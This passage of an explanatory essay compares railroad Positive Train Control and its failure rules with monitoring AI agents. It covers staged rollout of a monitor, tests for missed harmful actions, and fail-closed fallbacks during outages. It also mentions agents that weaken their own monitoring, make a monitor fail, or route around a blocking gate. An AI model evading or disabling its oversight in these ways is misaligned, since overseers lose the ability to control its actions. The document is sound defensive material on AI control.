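Working signals would have detected the switch and held the Amtrak train. The Federal Railroad Administration nevertheless named the crew's mistake as the probable cause and listed the switched-off signals as a contributing factor. NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train Head-on Collision with Stationary CSX Freight Train* puts the main responsibility on CSX, for running trains through the work without assessing and reducing the risk. It also faults Amtrak for not making its own assessment, and the regulator for having no effective rule to prevent such accidents.

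The NTSB's explanation is more useful. Congress had put wrongly set switches on its list of dangers because people forget to reset them, as they had at Graniteville. CSX removed the equipment that caught such mistakes and let trains continue at up to 59 mph. It could have made them approach each switch slowly enough to stop, which would have caused some delay. Trains reports that Amtrak later adopted the NTSB's guidance on switches during signal work, while the regulator only advised railroads to do so.

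### Introducing an agent monitor in stages

A company that wants to monitor its AI agents faces a smaller version of the same job, because the agents are usually already at work. If a new monitor blocks actions from the first day, it may interrupt much useful work and frustrate employees. The company can instead have the monitor start by recording which actions it would have blocked, then warn people about such actions, and finally block them.

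| Stage | What the monitor does | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Judges every action without interfering | It sees all the actions it should, catches planted dangers and makes few false stops |
| Warn | Tells the user about a danger, who can continue | Users understand the warnings and are usually right when they continue |
| Block, for one team | Stops the action | Agents cannot get around it, and staff can resume interrupted jobs |
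| Block, for everyone | Stops the action | The company repeats the tests after any important change |

Suppose the company's agents take 20,000 actions a day. In two weeks of recording, the monitor would evaluate 280,000 actions. If it flagged 0.4% of them, the company would have 1,120 to review, which would take about 19 hours at a minute each. Those reviews would be enough to give a good estimate of how many false stops the monitor would make.

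Those two weeks provide little evidence about missed violations. If ten actions in a million are harmful, the period will include about three. The company therefore needs to write its own examples of harmful actions and send them to the monitor without running them. If the monitor catches all of 300 such examples, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor would miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. The company cannot be as confident about dangers it did not think to include.

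The company should also check that the monitor receives every action. It can compare the monitor's log with a record the agents do not control, such as the cloud provider's list of changes. If a change appears only in the provider's list, the monitor does not cover the route it took. Even leading developers can have such gaps. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that some of OpenAI's training runs had gone unmonitored in the middle of that year. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which it described the same month in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

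A monitor that only records does not protect anything, so the company remains as exposed as Amtrak was at Philadelphia. It can avoid this for the worst and most clearly defined dangers by using fixed rules. A rule against deleting the live database, for example, rarely stops anything useful, and the company can test it in an afternoon and turn it on at once. The slower stages are for monitors that have to infer what the user meant, because they make more false stops.

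The DuPont derailment suggests that the warning stage should include practice, so that people don't see a warning for the first time in an emergency. The message should state the consequence, such as "this will delete all customer records", instead of showing an error code. The company can plant a few harmless tests to see how users respond. It should also review the warnings that users ignored. If users were nearly always right to ignore them, the monitor is too cautious to start blocking. If they often let through something harmful, the company has a reason to start blocking sooner. When agents work overnight with nobody there to read a warning, the company should go straight from recording to holding a small group of actions until morning.

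It makes sense to turn on blocking for one team first, much as a railroad began its trials on one section of line. Engineers can then see what happens to a job that the monitor stops halfway, and whether the agent looks for another way to finish it.

When the company later replaces the monitor with a better one, it could be left without a working monitor during the change, much as CSX was without signals at Cayce. It should keep the old monitor blocking actions while the new one only records, and switch only after the new one passes its tests. If the two cannot run together, the company can pause the agents or remove their access to anything they could permanently damage. Pausing agents for an hour would usually cost much less than stopping trains for three days.

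### When the agent changes every few weeks

Railroad certification relied on the equipment being controlled staying much the same. A locomotive may work for decades, and its brakes do not gain new abilities. AI agents change much faster. In November 2026 Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that rate, Google would release about 17 models in the seven months the railroad regulator took to review its first safety plan.

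Some of this difference is reasonable. A railroad needs a train, a crew and an empty track for each field test, while a company can run thousands of tests on an agent overnight. The company also doesn't have to adopt every new model, but it should know which of its earlier test results still apply after a change.

| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The agent's model | Missed violations, false stops and attempts to get around the monitor |
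| The monitor's model or instructions | Missed violations and false stops |
| The agent's tools or passwords | Whether every new route passes through the monitor |
| The agent's job | The list of dangers, and then the monitor's results on the new work |

A company can test a new monitor quickly by replaying recorded actions. Replaying does not work for a new agent, because the recordings show what the old agent did. The new one may use different commands, explain itself more persuasively or use a method the old one never tried. The company has to run the new agent on fresh tasks in a copy of its systems, then give it a small share of the real work before the rest. The company can keep fixed rules in force throughout the testing and rollout.

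Planted cases will reveal a large drop in performance more reliably than a small one. A monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions would miss about 30 cases out of 300, but chance alone could make that 20 or 40. If a new agent's actions raised the true miss rate from 10% to 12%, the company would probably not notice.

Experience in real use is harder to speed up. At 20,000 actions a day, with ten in a million harmful, the company would see one real harmful action every five days. If it changed models every two weeks, it would see about three from each, far too few to learn how that model tends to fail. It could learn more by keeping one model for longer on work that can do permanent damage and trying new models first on work that is easy to undo.

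## Operating it when it fails and when people rely on it

When the railroads finished installing PTC at the end of 2020, they still had to decide what their trains should do if it failed. Stopping every affected train strands passengers and freight, but letting the trains run leaves them with only the protection they had before PTC. A system that rarely fails can also lead people to depend on it for things it does not do.

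### Failing on the way and failing before departure

Federal rules are more lenient if PTC fails during a trip than if it fails to start. A train already on its way may continue at a reduced speed, which depends on the other protection on the line. The eCFR gives these limits in miles per hour:

| Protection still working | Passenger trains | Freight trains carrying gases poisonous to inhale | Other freight trains |
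|---|---|---|---|
| Cab signals with automatic train control | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Block signals | 59 | 40 | 49 |
| No block signals | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The crew must report the failure to the railroad that controls the track. If the locomotive's own PTC equipment has failed, the train may go only as far as the next place where the railroad repairs or exchanges such equipment. Where crews receive their instructions only through PTC, the train must stay at restricted speed, which is at most 20 mph, until the railroad has reserved the track ahead for it.

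A passenger train slowed from 79 to 59 mph needs about 44% less distance to stop, and any collision is less violent. But on a line with only ordinary signals, the engineer is again the only safeguard.

If PTC does not start up before a train enters PTC track, the regulator calls this an initialization failure, and the train generally may not run there. It is reasonable for this rule to be stricter than the one for trains that lose PTC on the way, because a train stuck between stations blocks the line, while a railroad can repair or replace a locomotive that has not left the terminal. Until the end of 2022, a temporary exception let trains with initialization failures leave under the same limits as trains that lost PTC on the way.

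### How often PTC fails

The most detailed figures come from *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues, 2026), which analysed help-desk records from four unnamed railroads. It calculated that PTC was active 99.79% of the time trains ran on PTC lines, so they ran without its protection for about one hour in 480. An earlier phase of the research had found 95.23%. Delays caused by PTC lowered the average train speed by only about 0.2%.

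Faulty hardware on the locomotive caused most of the unprotected time. Crews usually cannot fix it on the way, so they switch PTC off and continue to their destination or a repair point. Vieira and colleagues estimated that if hardware faults were 2.5 times rarer, the unprotected time would fall by 45%. Mistakes by people operating the system caused the most delay.

The study appeared in July 2026, but its data end in 2020, when the railroads were still finishing the installation. Software faults were becoming much rarer that year, so PTC may work better now, but the researchers also expected more hardware faults as the equipment aged. The records were also poor. Early in 2020, one railroad could not identify the cause of more than 30% of its PTC problems.

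More recently, the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024), counted about 894 freight trains and 236 passenger trains on which PTC failed to start in 2023. It also knew of eight outages that year that each affected several trains. The real numbers are probably higher, because the train counts leave out faults in a locomotive's own equipment and railroads reported the outages voluntarily.

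In *Just What is PTC Initialization?*, Schanoes roughly estimates that passenger trains have less than one failure in 3,000 trains, by comparing the 236 failures with the roughly 2,000 trains a day that Amtrak and two New York commuter railroads run. Including the other passenger railroads would lower the rate, while including faults on the locomotive would raise it. Railroads must report how many times they planned to start PTC, so the regulator could calculate a proper rate, but it published the 2023 failures without that number.

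### The proposal to keep trains running

In October 2024 the regulator proposed letting trains leave without PTC again, but only when one problem affects many trains, such as the failure of a back-office server. For the first 24 hours, trains could run under the limits that apply when PTC fails during a trip. After that, they would have to keep to restricted speed. A single train with faulty equipment would still have to stay where it was.

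The railroads strongly supported the idea. Commuter railroads pointed out that if PTC failed at midday, their passengers might have no train home. The unions accepted the aim but worried that the rule could make trains less safe or let railroads put off repairs. The 20 mph limit after the first day partly addresses that worry, because no railroad could run a normal timetable at that speed. Two commuter railroads told the regulator they had fixed recent outages in about two hours, so 24 hours would often be more than enough.

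Schanoes thinks PTC is too reliable for railroads to need an exception. Metro-North, where he used to work, had a cab-signal or train-control failure about once in 1,100 train movements, and could not send out a train with failed equipment. He says he could always find a working locomotive to lead the failed one to the workshop. That is a good argument for a single faulty locomotive, but a spare does not help when the server that all the locomotives depend on is down.

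His other objections are harder to answer. In *Anecdotes Are Not Data*, Schanoes complains that the regulator did not assess the added risk or say how long the eight outages lasted and how far they spread. He also finds it inconsistent that another part of the proposal would let an empty passenger train travel to a repair shop without PTC only if nobody was working on the track along its route, while during an outage all of a railroad's trains could run past track workers as long as the railroad had told everyone.

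The regulator expected the exception for outages to be worth $433,520 a year, or about $390 for each of the 1,100 trains it might help. This estimate includes fares and freight charges but not the time stranded passengers would lose. The proposal was still not part of the federal rules in July 2026.

On Friday 5 December 2025, PTC servers went down at two Florida railroads, the passenger railroad Brightline and the freight railroad Florida East Coast Railway. Both companies asked that day for permission to run without PTC, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests to Operate* (2025). The regulator granted it the same day, with speed limits and other restrictions, until the end of Monday. It normally invites comments for 20 days and has 45 days to decide. This time the public could comment until 19 December, eleven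 days after the permission expired.

The existing process therefore worked quickly enough, at least when two railroads needed help on a working day. A standing rule would let crews learn the limits in advance and spare officials from judging each case in a hurry. It could also be stricter than case-by-case decisions. If the Florida outage had lasted into Saturday evening, the proposed rule would have held trains to 20 mph, whatever limits the regulator had set on Friday.

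### Seven collisions at restricted speed

In September 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration warned railroads about a danger that can arise when PTC is working. Its *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 in which crews appear to have broken the rules on restricted speed or the related signals. In one, a moving train hit a standing train, and the derailed cars obstructed the next track, where a third train hit them. Another collision injured passengers and crew.

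Restricted speed requires the crew to be able to stop within half the distance they can see and never to exceed 20 mph. In its Restricted Mode, PTC usually enforces only the 20 mph maximum. It cannot measure how far the engineer can see, and in this mode it does not detect standing equipment or a switch in the wrong position.

Suppose the crew of the freight train from the earlier example can see 200 metres around a curve. They must be able to stop within 100 metres. If the brakes slow the train by 0.15 metres per second every second, the highest permitted speed is about 12 mph. At 20 mph the train would need about 270 metres to stop, even without counting the delay before the brakes take hold. If another train were standing 200 metres ahead, the freight train would hit it at about 10 mph, and PTC would not have intervened.

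The regulator believes that some crews treat the speed PTC enforces as the safe speed. The collision speeds only partly fit this explanation. Five of the seven trains were going between 12 and 20 mph, where PTC in Restricted Mode would not normally brake them. The other two were going 27 and 30 mph, so their crews cannot simply have been trusting a 20 mph limit that PTC was enforcing.

The findings are preliminary, and the regulator also mentions distraction, poor visibility and the way crews handled their trains. It gives no figures from before PTC, so the list cannot show whether these collisions have become more common. Still, the misunderstanding is easy to understand, because a computer very reliably enforces one half of a rule but leaves the crew to follow the half that prevents the collision.

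### What researchers expected

The regulator had asked about over-reliance long before Congress required PTC. *"Reliance" and "Distraction" Effects in PTC Automation* (Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey, 1999) defined over-reliance as relying on the system more than its designers or managers intend, and called it a well-known problem with few easy remedies. The paper recommended leaving the driving to the engineer until the train reached a limit, sounding a clear alarm whenever PTC failed, and training crews on failures in a simulator.

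They doubted that crews would deliberately take more risks because of the added safety margin, since the locomotive's event recorders would reveal it. That argument has a gap at restricted speed, because a recorder can show that a train was going 19 mph but not how far the engineer could see. The regulator now recommends that railroads check cab video along with the recorder data, and test more crews as they follow other trains onto occupied track.

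Early interviews suggested that crews relied little on positive train control (PTC). For *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study*, Hooey, Marfise and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 railroad workers who had reported a close call involving PTC. When asked whether they tended to rely on PTC for handling the train, 37 said no. This was sensible, since 30 of them had seen PTC fail to enforce a known restriction in the previous three months. PTC had increased the workload for 26 and reduced it for none, and 30 said it had recently distracted them.

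These workers had all reported a problem with PTC, so they probably trusted it less than most crews. People may also rely on PTC without noticing. An engineer who never lets PTC do the braking could still think of 20 mph as the safe speed whenever the screen shows Restricted Mode. Trust may have grown since 2021. Sheridan and colleagues describe experiments in which people trusted a machine less and watched it more closely after it made mistakes, and a more reliable PTC gives crews fewer reasons to watch it.

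About two-thirds of the crew members interviewed also said they had received inadequate training, or none, on what to do when PTC failed. After a failure, 17 of the 40 needed a minute or two to readjust to driving without it, and seven needed longer. A train going 50 mph covers more than a mile and a half in two minutes.

### What PTC has prevented since 2020

It is hard to tell how much safer PTC has made the railroads. Railroads must report every quarter how often PTC braked a train and how often it is reasonable to assume that this prevented an accident, but the Federal Register notice explaining the requirement, *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), gives no totals.

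Even a total of the violations PTC stopped would not show how many accidents it prevented. Trains exceeded their authority 820 times in 2007 and 2008, and only 12 of those violations led to accidents. At that rate, a railroad that counted every stopped violation as a prevented accident would overstate the benefit almost seventyfold.

We cannot answer the question from general accident statistics either. *Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* reports that the train accident rate has fallen 31% since 2005 and 13% since 2023, and attributes some of the decline to PTC. But the railroads had finished implementing PTC before 2023, so its introduction cannot explain the later fall. PTC also targets such a small share of train accidents that even if it worked perfectly, the overall rate would barely change.

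A better test would count only the four kinds of accident that PTC is meant to prevent, on the lines that have it. The NTSB investigated about two a year in the decade after the law passed, so a lasting drop would be visible within several years. Deaths would be a less reliable measure, because a single collision like Chatsworth can kill more people than die in several ordinary years.

### When an agent's monitor is down

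A company that monitors its AI agents should also decide in advance what they may do when the monitor is unavailable. If the software treats a missing answer from an action gate as permission, an outage removes the protection without anyone noticing. The software should instead treat a missing answer as a refusal and then apply a smaller set of permissions that does not depend on the monitor.

A gate can also fail by approving everything, which is harder to notice than a gate that stops responding. The company can send it a fake dangerous request every few minutes and switch to the smaller set of permissions if the gate approves one.

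For the coding agent discussed earlier, the fallback might look like this:

| What the agent tries to do | While the monitor is down | For how long | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files that its job already uses, except passwords and customer records | Allowed | 4 hours | The user |
| Edit a separate copy of the project | Allowed, but the changes stay there until the monitor has checked them | 4 hours | The user |
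| Change a live system | Only to bring a half-finished job to a safe stopping point, with an engineer's approval | 1 hour | The engineer on call |
| Send anything outside the company | Blocked | Until the monitor works again | The security team |
| Delete live data, backups or keys | Blocked, even if the user approves | Until the monitor works again | The security team |
| Start a new job | Blocked | Until the monitor works again | The user |

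Like the railroad rules, the table has different provisions for work in progress and work that has not started. Delaying a new job does little harm, but stopping a database migration halfway can do more. The four-hour limit, like the regulator's 24-hour limit, gives a team reason to hurry the repair even if it can manage under the fallback. When the time runs out, the agents should pause.

The fixed rules that block deletions should run separately from the monitor, so that one failure does not disable both. The company should also rehearse a monitor outage by switching the monitor off in a test copy of its systems. Otherwise its engineers will learn the procedure during a real outage, as many train crews apparently did.

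### Stopping all the work or continuing under limits

Suppose 200 employees use agents that take a combined 20,000 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 is harmful. If the monitor is down for four hours, the agents will take about 3,300 actions at the average rate, and the chance that at least one is harmful is about one in 30. A working monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions would have reduced the chance that one gets through to about one in 300.

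Stopping all the agents might cost each employee half an hour of work, or $6,000 in total at $60 an hour. On average, it would prevent 0.03 harmful actions that the monitor would have caught, so it pays off only if the average harmful action costs more than about $200,000. Most mistakes in a project file cost far less, but losing the only copy of a customer database could cost far more. If limits depend on the type of action, the company can keep much of the work where mistakes are cheap and reversible while removing most of the risk of expensive ones.

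This calculation assumes that agents behave the same way with or without the monitor. That is reasonable if a server has failed for an ordinary reason, but not if an agent caused the outage, and agents at OpenAI have already weakened their monitoring. If engineers cannot quickly find out why the monitor stopped, they should pause all the agents that could have reached it.

The fallback should also never let an agent do anything it could not do with the monitor running. Railroads already follow this principle, since an engineer who switches off PTC has to drive more slowly. If an agent could finish its task faster without the monitor, it would have a reason to make the monitor fail.

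### Users who stop reading

During an outage, a fallback should reduce what the agent can do, instead of sending users hundreds of extra requests to approve actions that the monitor would have checked. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggests that users would be a poor substitute for the monitor, since the paid testers usually approved the plainly dangerous command.

Users who skim may also be making a sensible choice. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and each takes ten seconds to read, a user has to read for about 280 hours to encounter one harmful request. At $60 an hour, that costs nearly $17,000, and the user might still miss it. Sheridan and colleagues cite the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator ought to check.

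The company can change this calculation by asking only about the riskiest one in every 200 actions. If the harmful action is among them, the user has to read 500 requests, which takes less than an hour and a half and costs about $83. Requests are also rarer, so the user is less likely to approve them out of habit.

People also check less when a machine is checking for them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that warned them of most problems. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the problems it failed to mention, while students without one missed about 3% of the same problems. The students were not trained pilots, and the task was much simpler than reviewing software, but the difference is large.

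Whether this makes a monitor harmful depends on how good the human check was before. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 60 of every 100 harmful software changes. The company then adds a gate that covers half of those 100 changes and catches 90% of that half, or 45. If the reviewer stays just as careful, the two together will catch 78, assuming their misses are unrelated. If the reviewer stops reading because the gate seems to work, the company will catch only 45, down from 60 before it added the gate.

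If its reviewers were like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the company would still be better off, since those testers caught so little to begin with. It would lose protection only against dangers the gate does not cover, as a crew does when it trusts PTC to detect a standing train.

The company can make this mistake less likely by having the gate report exactly what it checked. "No deletion or outside transfer found" gives a reviewer a reason to keep reading, while "approved" suggests somebody has already judged the whole change. The company can also plant harmless examples of dangers the gate is not designed to catch, and count how many the reviewers find before and after introducing the gate. If the number falls, the reviewers are relying on the gate to catch problems it does not check for.
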